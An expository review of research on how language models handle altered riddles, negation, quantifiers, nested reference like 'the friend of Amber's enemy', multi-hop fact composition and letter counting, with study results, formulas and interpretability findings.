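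Nobody seems to have published results for altered riddles on the best models of late 2026 with reasoning on. The closest available test is SimpleBench, which has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them trick questions. Its website lists a human average of 83.7%, based on nine people, and a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable. Tabbit lists later scores of 86.6% for Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, both above the human average. These models are clearly good at reading questions that are designed to mislead. But a model could do well on SimpleBench by suspecting a trick, which is the wrong approach to an altered riddle.

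### Missed word or assumed mistake?

The cowboy error has two common interpretations. The model may give "Monday" too little weight, as in the earlier calculation. Or it may register the word but treat the question as a misquoted famous riddle and answer the original, in which case its answer should mention that assumption.

Some models openly correct the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues include a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all three "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. One model wrote that it was interpreting this phrase as "randomly pick a direction", then answered 3/4. The phrase is strange enough that a person might have made the same correction.

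Jang and colleagues saw this often enough to name it "input distrust". One of their prompts included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Other errors fit neither interpretation. In a variant of the lion puzzle, the lions haven't eaten in three days. A model repeated "3 days" correctly, then explained that the lions would be dead or very weak by then. It reproduced the number without treating it as a mistake, but changed the facts about lions to fit the old answer.

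Something similar happened when Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, tried a version of the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The original answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In the altered version, the surgeon is "emphatically male" and is the boy's father. Willison (2025) reports in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Claude Sonnet 4 concluded that the boy must have two fathers. The model had used the changed words, since it didn't repeat the old answer, but it still answered as if the riddle had a twist.

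Willison's post also shows that Anthropic knew about the problem. Its standing instructions for the previous model, Claude 3.7, required the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word, to check whether the puzzle was a new variant. Anthropic dropped this requirement for Claude 4. When Willison restored it, Sonnet 4 still failed the surgeon riddle. This is only an informal test of one riddle, but it suggests that making a model look at every word isn't always enough.

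If models assume a misquotation, telling them that the wording is correct should help. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding a hint that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. On the altered AIME problems, three versions of the hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to between 36% and 43%. On another set of altered problems, accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points. The model may therefore make some of its errors because it assumes the wording is wrong, but the hint could also have worked by making it read more carefully.

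A better test would separate these two effects. Researchers could give a model the 30 altered riddles in three forms: with no instruction, with an instruction to read every word carefully, and with a statement that the wording is exactly as intended. If models mostly miss the changed word, the instruction should help about as much as the statement. If they mostly treat the change as a misquotation, the statement should help much more. If neither helps, the model is probably answering as if there were a trick because the question sounds like a riddle, regardless of how it interprets the changed word.

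## Small words that reverse a sentence: negation and quantifiers

Words like "not", "few" and "unless" can reverse what follows from a sentence, even though they don't name anything as "Friday" and "Monday" do. For example, "The alarm sounds if the door is open" and "The alarm sounds unless the door is open" describe the same alarm and door, and their embeddings are probably very similar, but someone who opens the door should expect noise only in the first case. A model that relied on the gist would treat the two sentences alike.

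"Most" and "few" are quantifiers, words for how many things a statement covers. "Most birds can fly" means that more than half of birds can fly, and "Few birds can fly" means that only a small share can, so the two sentences can't both be true. Replacing "most" with "few" would change a reader's guess about whether a newly discovered bird can fly from yes to no.

For a model that predicts the next word, the difference is less clear. Texts about birds often mention flying, so "fly" is likely after "Most birds can". It is also fairly likely after "Few birds can", where it isn't necessarily wrong, because the sentence might end with "fly backwards".

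The word "few" may therefore make "fly" much less likely and still leave it as the top answer. In the earlier calculation, "Monday" similarly counted against the old cowboy riddle, but not enough to change the answer.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Masked models such as BERT fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted words like "not" into thousands of fill-in-the-blank statements. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", with slightly more confidence for "Birds cannot".

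This example is more extreme than the averages. On the commonsense statements, BERT's first choice stayed the same in 31% of cases. ELMo, an older kind of model, did worse, keeping its first choice in up to 89% of cases for one group of facts. The models also had to fill every blank, even when they had no good answer.

In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger found the same problem with a smaller set of sentences. BERT correctly preferred "a robin is a bird" to "a robin is a tree", but it also preferred "a robin is not a bird" to "a robin is not a tree".

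Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. To test this, they trained a new BERT to fill in blanks in an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorized about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right, which showed that the network could learn negation.

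### Why larger models did worse

Larger models usually do better, but on some of these tests they did worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) gave 22 models sentences like "Most squirrels gather" and "Few squirrels gather" and compared the probabilities of "nuts" and "nails". They counted "nuts" as correct after "most" and "nails" after "few". Larger models generally did better with "most" and worse with "few". Adding a full stop after the final word, which rules out endings like "nuts in summer", gave similar results.

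"Few squirrels gather nails" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so it's a strange standard for a model that predicts text. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) reanalysed the same probabilities and found that removing the quantifier produced almost identical curves. The test had mostly measured how well models predicted that squirrels gather nuts. Michaelov and Bergen had also attributed the trend to typicality, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the trend shows a declining grasp of "few".

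Gupta instead kept the final word fixed and checked whether "nuts" became less likely when "few" replaced "most". Larger models did better on this measure, but the best score was only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained how the same thing could happen with "not". They wrote two-choice questions such as "Child does not want?", with the options "love" and "marriage", where "marriage" counts as correct. Answering requires both knowing the answer to the original question and applying the "not".

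A simple formula captures the idea. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original questions and *n* the chance that it uses the "not". If it uses the "not", it is right with probability *a*. If it ignores it, it is right only when it would have got the original question wrong:

P(correct) = *na* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

A small model with *a* = 0.6 and *n* = 0 scores 40%. A larger model that has learned more but still ignores "not" (*a* = 0.9, *n* = 0) scores 10%. An even larger model with *a* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.9 scores 86%. Performance therefore falls and then rises as models grow, forming a U-shaped curve.

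Zhang and colleagues found this progression in real models, though with only 100 questions. As models grew, their knowledge improved steadily, while their ability to tell negated questions from the originals stayed low and then rose quickly. Better prompts and further training made this rise happen in smaller models. Three of the four model families got worse with size when given plain prompts, but all four got better when the prompts included worked examples with reasoning steps.

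Other tasks from the same period followed a similar course. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest that found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of them recovered in still larger models. Giving the models a single worked example made the decline level off or reverse on all the tasks. Instruction tuning also helped with negation, but among the early instruction-tuned models in Michaelov and Bergen's study, larger ones still did worse on "few" than smaller ones.

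### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Models still make this mistake, although the old trend has mostly disappeared. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses about 105,000 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a good answer to the second. The table shows how often models repeated their original answer, counting only cases where that answer had been correct.

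| Model | Original questions correct | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |

Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones did better. When models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

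When a question was negated, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident of it. One might expect the opposite, since knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should make it easier to avoid saying "Madrid". Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that favours Paris will do well when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, and badly when asked the same about France.

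These questions are very odd, though. The benchmark includes "What is by no means the capital of India?", and Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but not whether anyone would ask them. Some models may have treated the negation as a mistake, as they sometimes do with the changes in altered riddles. The results also don't include a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off.

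Elkins and Chun (2026) used more natural sentences in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. For that dilemma, the models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". A consistent model should agree with only one of these, so its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%.

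Four small open models agreed with the "should" versions 24% of the time and with the "should not" versions 23% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with both. Eight American commercial models were much closer to consistent, with rates of 25% and 66%.

But some cases were far from the average. Given the statement that the repairman should not rob the store, the same commercial models answered "disagree" 98% of the time. It is unlikely that all of these answers favoured robbery. The instructions didn't define "disagree", and the models had to choose before giving their reasons, so the answer may have expressed disapproval of the robbery. Human coders checked 102 responses that had been scored as supporting an action and found that 25 of them opposed it.

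Reasoning seems to make models more consistent. Elkins and Chun scored how much each model's position changed across four wordings, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18, so the best models were fairly stable.

Evidence on quantifiers in recent models is thinner. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests which quantifiers people and models choose for different proportions of objects. The reasoning model o4-mini used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for increasingly large proportions, as people do. Most models without reasoning didn't follow this order. The test covers choosing the right quantifier, which is a different skill from drawing the right conclusion from one.

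### What happens to "not" inside a model

A model that answers "Madrid" may have failed to detect the "not", or detected it but given it too little weight. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six open models with prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compares the probabilities of two answers, one correct for the negated prompt and the other correct if "not" is removed.

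The models chose correctly for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, about as well as guessing. Adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in 95–98% of cases, but often not far enough to make the correct answer more probable than the familiar one.

Zhou and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1 8B processes "not". By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could use the vector at the negated phrase to tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. In the middle layers, the model often built a representation of the negated word's opposite. For "not gas", for example, attention added information that made "solid" more likely.

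Attention in later layers then favoured the answer to the positive prompt. When the researchers blocked most of this late attention, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 51% to 68%, and the other five models improved too. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best result for each model, which probably exaggerates the gains. Still, blocking attention can't add knowledge of what "not" means, so some of the necessary information must already have been in the models.

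Yoon and colleagues studied Gemma 3 12B in a similar way. They found that "not" first changes the vectors at words like "the capital of", which then affect the vector at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The change at that position points in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average change from the vector restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The subtraction had much less effect in Qwen3.5 9B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer tested most closely, so some models may handle negation differently.

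In Gemma, the "not" mainly reduced attention to "Spain", strengthened the general idea of a city, and made a few favourite cities more likely. These changes were weaker when the model wrongly repeated its answer. One attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in a selected group of neurons corrected about 41% of the failures.

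The two studies disagree about the main mechanism. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly construct an opposite, while Yoon and colleagues found that they weaken the original answer and promote another answer they favour. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because "not gas" suggests "solid" or "liquid", while "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite. Both studies attribute most of the error to how models use the "not", rather than to whether they represent it. Nobody outside the companies that built GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 can examine them in this way, so those models' mistakes could have another cause.

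Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma to make larger corrections when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other kinds, with little loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share about as much, but mostly by teaching the model to give the same few answers to everything.

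### Double negation and longer arguments

Two negations can cancel out, so a model that just became more cautious after every "not" would get them wrong. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests this with possible continuations of a sentence. "It is red" is a strange continuation of "Ann doesn't own a car", because there is no car, but it makes sense after "It isn't true that Ann doesn't own a car".

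All the models rated the continuation as more likely after a positive sentence than after a single negation, but three of them struggled to rate it as more likely after a double negation than after a single one. Adding "in fact" helped most models, possibly because the phrase often occurs with double negation. But the phrase also led some models to rate the continuation as least likely after the positive sentence, where it makes sense. They may have been relying on the familiar phrase instead of working out that the negations cancel.

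Formal logic removes such clues. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models tested had trouble with basic ideas about negation when checking proofs. One rule allows "not not *p*" to become *p*. In one example, an explanation wrongly rejects using this rule on "not not (not *C* and *A*)" because the formula contains three negations. Whether the rule works depends on what each "not" applies to rather than how many there are. It works here because the third "not" is inside the brackets and applies only to *C*.

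Negation doesn't always cause trouble in longer arguments, however. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models scoring above 90% overall generally handled it well, even in arguments with more than three premises. But GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three patterns when given no worked examples, and Claude 3 Opus did worse on one of them.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds very different accuracy depending on whether a statement expresses negation with a prefix, as in "improbable", or with the word "not", although the meaning is the same.

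### Instructions not to do something

Negated instructions pose an extra difficulty because telling a model not to use a word puts that word in the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to complete "The capital of France is" without writing "Paris".

How often it broke the rule depended on *P*₀, the probability that it would have given the word without the instruction:

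P(forbidden word) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

This formula gives about 5% when *P*₀ is close to 0 and 45% when it is close to 1. It describes the average well, but individual prompts varied a lot. The instruction, which names the forbidden word, made that word more likely in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In most failures, the instruction did not reduce the word's probability enough.

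The test was also rather unfair. The model had to answer in exactly one English word, and "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to the question about France. It could only break the rule or give a wrong answer, so writing "Paris" doesn't prove that it misunderstood "do not".

Robots provide a clearer case, since they can often obey a prohibition and still complete the task. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One of them, π0.5, succeeded on 2.6% of negated instructions in simulation. A small amount of extra training raised this to 88.5%, and success with real objects rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. The training used only images and text, with no new examples of movements. The robot could therefore apparently already perform the actions, and mainly needed to learn which objects the instruction ruled out.

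## Phrases whose meaning must be built step by step

To identify "the friend of Amber's enemy", a reader must first work out who Amber's enemy is. The phrase obviously refers to somebody connected with Amber, but that isn't enough to identify the person. Phrases like this test whether a model combines the meanings of words or just produces a plausible answer.

Suppose there are four people, each with one friend and one enemy:

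| Person | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | Christina | Dana |
| Bryan | Dana | Christina |
| Christina | Amber | Bryan |
| Dana | Bryan | Amber |

Amber's enemy is Dana, and Dana's friend is Bryan, so the friend of Amber's enemy is Bryan. A model that stops after the first step will answer "Dana", and one that skips the word "enemy" will answer "Christina", Amber's own friend.

The example comes from *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026). Among these four people, swapping "friend" and "enemy" in such a phrase never changes the answer ("the enemy of Amber's friend" is also Bryan), so a model could ignore their order and still be right. The experiment itself used six people and added parents and children, so order could matter.

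### Finding the person and writing the formula

"Amber's friend" and "Bryan's enemy" both refer to Christina, but they describe her differently. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a phrase's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it picks that thing out. Evelo and colleagues tested the two separately with the Personal Relation Task. In half the questions, the model had to name the person. In the other half, it had to rewrite the phrase as a formula, such as friend(enemy(amber)), which shows how the words combine but not who the phrase refers to.

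A model can write that formula by rearranging the words and adding brackets. The researchers therefore made a second version in which arbitrary letters stand for the people and relations. If Amber is *h*, "parent" is *k* and "friend" is *x*, then "Amber's parent's friend" becomes *x*(*k*(*h*)), and a letter also stands for the person this phrase refers to.

Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered 1,280 questions each. The researchers also tested 32 people, but only on phrases with two relations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

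| Relations in the phrase | Person, by name | Person, by letter | Formula in words | Formula in letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (people) | 84% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| 2 (models) | 97% | 84% | 98% | 94% |
| 3 (models) | 96% | 67% | 96% | 94% |
| 4 (models) | 95% | 58% | 98% | 94% |
| 5 (models) | 87% | 56% | 96% | 92% |

Evelo and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding the person and models are better at writing the formula, which they connect to models learning from text alone. But the contrast comes almost entirely from the tasks that used letters instead of ordinary words. When the tasks used ordinary words, people did no better at finding the person than at writing the formula, and the models were good at both. People did badly when they had to write things like *x*(*k*(*h*)), a notation that most of them have probably never used.

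Depth also affects accuracy more with letters than with names. With names, the models found the right person at least 95% of the time for phrases of up to four relations. They are very unlikely to have seen these phrases before, so the result is hard to explain if they only reuse familiar wording. With letters, accuracy fell steeply as phrases got longer, even though the rule for combining relations was the same. However, the letters add a translation step, so this doesn't test the rule alone.

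Accuracy fell more than occasional slips would explain. Qwen2.5 found 88% of the people by letter when the phrase had two relations. If each step had the same chance of success however long the phrase, that chance would be about 94%, and the model would find 72% with five relations. It found 25%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six people. A version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell only from 85% to 78%. Extra training in working through steps removed most of the problem, which suggests that the original model had trouble carrying out a long procedure.

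Every prompt included a worked example with its steps written out, and the researchers asked for answers in the same format. So even the models without a reasoning mode could write down that Amber's enemy is Dana before looking for Dana's friend. The high scores don't show that these models could find the answer without writing out the steps.

### From SCAN and COGS to the compositionality gap

Earlier tests trained small networks from scratch. The best known is SCAN, the miniature command language in which Lake and Baroni's networks couldn't combine "jump" with other words. In COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Networks trained on such tests generally did badly on new combinations, according to Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*

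Later results showed that the early failures weren't a permanent limit of neural networks. Khandelwal and Pavlick point to a 2020 study in which a network first trained on ordinary text matched or beat designs built specially for SCAN and a similar test. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported human-like generalization in a network trained by meta-learning, which uses many small learning problems instead of one large one.

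A high score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a high score on another, though. Evelo and colleagues cite a study in which the model T5 did well on COGS but not on SCAN. They also note that the formulas in COGS reuse words from the sentence, so a system can get part of the answer by copying.

For large language models, researchers mostly use questions that join two facts, called two-hop questions. Press and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 models often knew both facts and still got the joint question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap:

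gap = P(joint question wrong | both single questions right)

If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of the joint questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. These numbers probably overstate the problem, because the prompts gave ten examples of inputs and outputs without explaining the task. A model could know every author and birth year but fail to infer the task from the examples. When the prompts included instructions, the gap remained but was much smaller for Llama 3 70B.

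The gap widens with more steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two older models failed questions when they knew each required fact. Llama 3 8B failed 41% of such questions with two hops and 59% with three or four. GPT-J failed 56% with two hops, 73% with three and 81% with four.

When a model gets a two-hop question wrong, it often gives the answer to the first step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models got nearly all the single facts right but answered only about half of the two-hop questions correctly. A typical mistake was to give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. This answer identifies the right country but leaves out the step required by the word "capital".

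Part of the gap may come from unreliable recall of the individual facts rather than from trouble combining them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a question correctly once without knowing the answer reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time and combines facts perfectly. After passing a test on each fact, it will recall both again only 64% of the time, so it will still show a gap of 36%. In the models studied, writing out steps cut the remaining failures by a factor of three to five.

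### Looking for the intermediate answer inside a model

A model asked when the director of *Cape Fear* was born could identify Martin Scorsese and then recall that he was born in 1942. It could also link the film directly to the year, much as people know that "kick the bucket" means "die" without thinking about a bucket.

A direct link would be evidence that the model maps a whole phrase to an answer without working out what its parts refer to. It would also explain why changing one part might have no effect on the answer. A model that had linked the film straight to 1942 couldn't use the information that somebody else had directed it.

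Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer with the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Suppose a model has to give the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish. If "authentic" ranks near the top partway through, the model has probably computed the opposite before translating it. The researchers scored each intermediate answer as 1 divided by its rank and kept the highest score from any layer.

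For opposites in Spanish, the intermediate word was clearly present in nearly every example that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, but for the birth years of films' directors, it was almost always missing. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had either a very low score (below 0.1) or a high one (at least 0.5), so the same model apparently uses both methods. Neither method was much more accurate.

What best predicted the method was the geometry of the embeddings. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector that, when added to the embedding of any input, gives roughly the vector of the right answer:

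answer ≈ input + shift

Tasks where a single shift worked better showed weaker signs of an intermediate answer. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, but only 30% when the researchers read the layers with another method. The measure of how well a single shift works may also partly reflect how similar a task's answers are. Years of birth, for example, are fairly similar tokens, so one shift could land near all of them without picking out the right one.

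When the lens found an intermediate word, the researchers could check that the model used it. They took a vector from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a different word into German and inserted it into the Spanish run. This made the Spanish translation of that other opposite more likely, so the vector encoded the opposite itself and later layers used it.

Not finding a director is much weaker evidence, because the logit lens can read only what a middle layer stores in the same form as the last layer. "Martin Scorsese" also takes several tokens, and the researchers searched only for the first. They acknowledge that their methods can decode only some of what a model represents.

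*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that estimates how a vector in a given layer affects what the model may write later, averaged over a thousand texts. It finds meaningful words in layers where the logit lens produces gibberish. But it too is limited to concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Finding nothing with either lens shows only that the intermediate answer isn't stored in a form that lens can read.

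The order in which answers appear can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that in questions with three or four hops, but not in those with two, the final answer could often be decoded in an earlier layer than the intermediate answers. They suggest that a long question activates many related facts at once, including the final answer, and that later layers then select from them. This resembles pattern matching more than working through the hops in order.

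Another approach is to remove the shortcuts from the questions. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower might get "Paris" from the tower alone. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. So models can combine facts without a shortcut, but how well they do it depends heavily on the facts.

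### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself, plus two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, made from some of them. The network answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had been the second step of some training question, but failed if that fact had appeared only by itself, however long the training lasted.

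The cause seems to be where each step happens. The network looked up single facts in its lower layers, and its upper layers mostly turned the result into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers found the intermediate answer, but by then the computation had passed the layers that look up facts. If real language models work similarly, a model could get as far as "Denmark" and have no suitable layers left for finding the capital, which would be a case of lost access.

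Writing out the steps avoids this problem, because once the model writes "Denmark", the word goes back in at the first layer and the model can look up its capital as a single fact.

A looped network does something similar without writing anything, by running its vectors through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that looping let their network answer the questions it had failed. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an ordinary looped network answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate answer was missing from all two-hop training examples. Two new designs that pass the intermediate answer on as a token embedding got nearly all of them right, but only if trained just to predict answers. When Zhang and Chen trained this kind of network to predict every token, as is done with language models, its accuracy rose and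 then declined.

Training on combined facts also helps, within limits. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that models of every size tested stayed at chance on two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in combined examples, even though they had learned the single facts perfectly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops.

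*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Qwen3.5 models trained to answer two- and three-hop questions from supplied passages also improved on four-hop questions. They had evidently learned something more general than a list of familiar combinations.

### Answering in one go

Small models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave base models three birth years and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would give 33%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and most of that gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

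The largest models have improved a lot. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) made models answer questions immediately, without writing any steps. For example, they had to name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and says there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned out of sight.

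Gemini reached these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after each question. Without them, it got 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or the elements, but they add tokens at which the model can do more computation. So some of the failures must come from too little computation rather than missing facts.

When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. This setup is close to the Personal Relation Task, but without the written steps.

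Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found another large improvement in an informal test with 24 handwritten prompts. One series asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in a surname. The surname belongs to the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named. The questions differ only in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
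|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four descriptions lead to the same city, and Astra always answered correctly when the question named it. The errors in the other rows must therefore come from the added steps. Each row is based on only 20 or 50 attempts per model, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% probably isn't.

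It is unclear what made Astra so much better. Subramani suspects Astra is a looped model, which would fit the explanation that ordinary models run out of suitable layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, cautions that the press report about looping may have misunderstood the technique. He adds that making a model larger also gives it more computation before each token.

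## Counting and locating the letters in a word

Counting the r's in "strawberry" also takes several steps. A model has to recall the spelling, find the r's and add them up. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all of this before it writes anything. Even the largest models used to answer that the word has only two r's.

The tokenizer makes the first step harder. Rabe, Clymo and Dong show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but "STRAWBERRY" into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". A bracket or full stop before the word changes the first token again. The sixteen variants they list involve 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling of each from its training text.

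Models still learn much about how tokens are spelled. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with roughly 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, while Amber, the weakest model, spelled 59% perfectly.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained small classifiers to find where in a model the letters can be read. From the embedding alone, the classifiers predicted a token's first letter correctly more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but they did worse with each later letter. While a model was spelling a word, the classifiers could read the later letters almost perfectly only in its higher layers. So a model seems to reconstruct much of the spelling one letter at a time as it writes. It can't do this if it has to give a count immediately.

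### Counting is easier than locating

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on four kinds of questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters. For example, a model had to count the s's in "mississippi" or give the position of the last "n" in "cinnamon". It had to answer with only a number.

| Model | Count a given letter | Count the different letters | Find a letter's first position | Find its last position |
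|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 47% | 43% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 45% | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 52% | 29% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 57% | 58% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 31% | 21% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 43% | 34% | 21% |
| Average | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% |

All seven models are now old, so we can't use these scores to judge how well current models do. The "strawberry" type of question was the easiest of the four for these seven.

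Models may do better at counting letters than at locating them partly because a letter's count is easier to guess than its position. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would probably do quite well. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to undercount and were less accurate when the true count was higher, as would happen if they were guessing this way. The position questions also told models to count from 0, as programmers do, so a model that started from 1 would be wrong even if it had found the letter.

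Uzan and Pinter then measured how properties of a word correlate with the accuracy of the answers. For counting, the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered (an average correlation of −.05). The word's length (−.21) and the true count (−.31) mattered more.

In GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, accuracy at locating a letter fell as the token containing it got longer, with correlations of −.25 for first positions and −.26 for last positions. No other property correlated as strongly, but a correlation of −.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy. In some weaker models, the letter's position in the word mattered more than token length.

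It makes sense that long tokens would make letter positions harder to identify. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model that knows the lengths of the first two tokens can work out that "berry" starts at the sixth letter. If the whole word is one token, the model has to work out every position from what it has learned about that token.

A newer test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covered eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. When the models had to give the length of a string without reasoning, their accuracy on English words fell from 98% for words of one token to 46% for words of six or more tokens.

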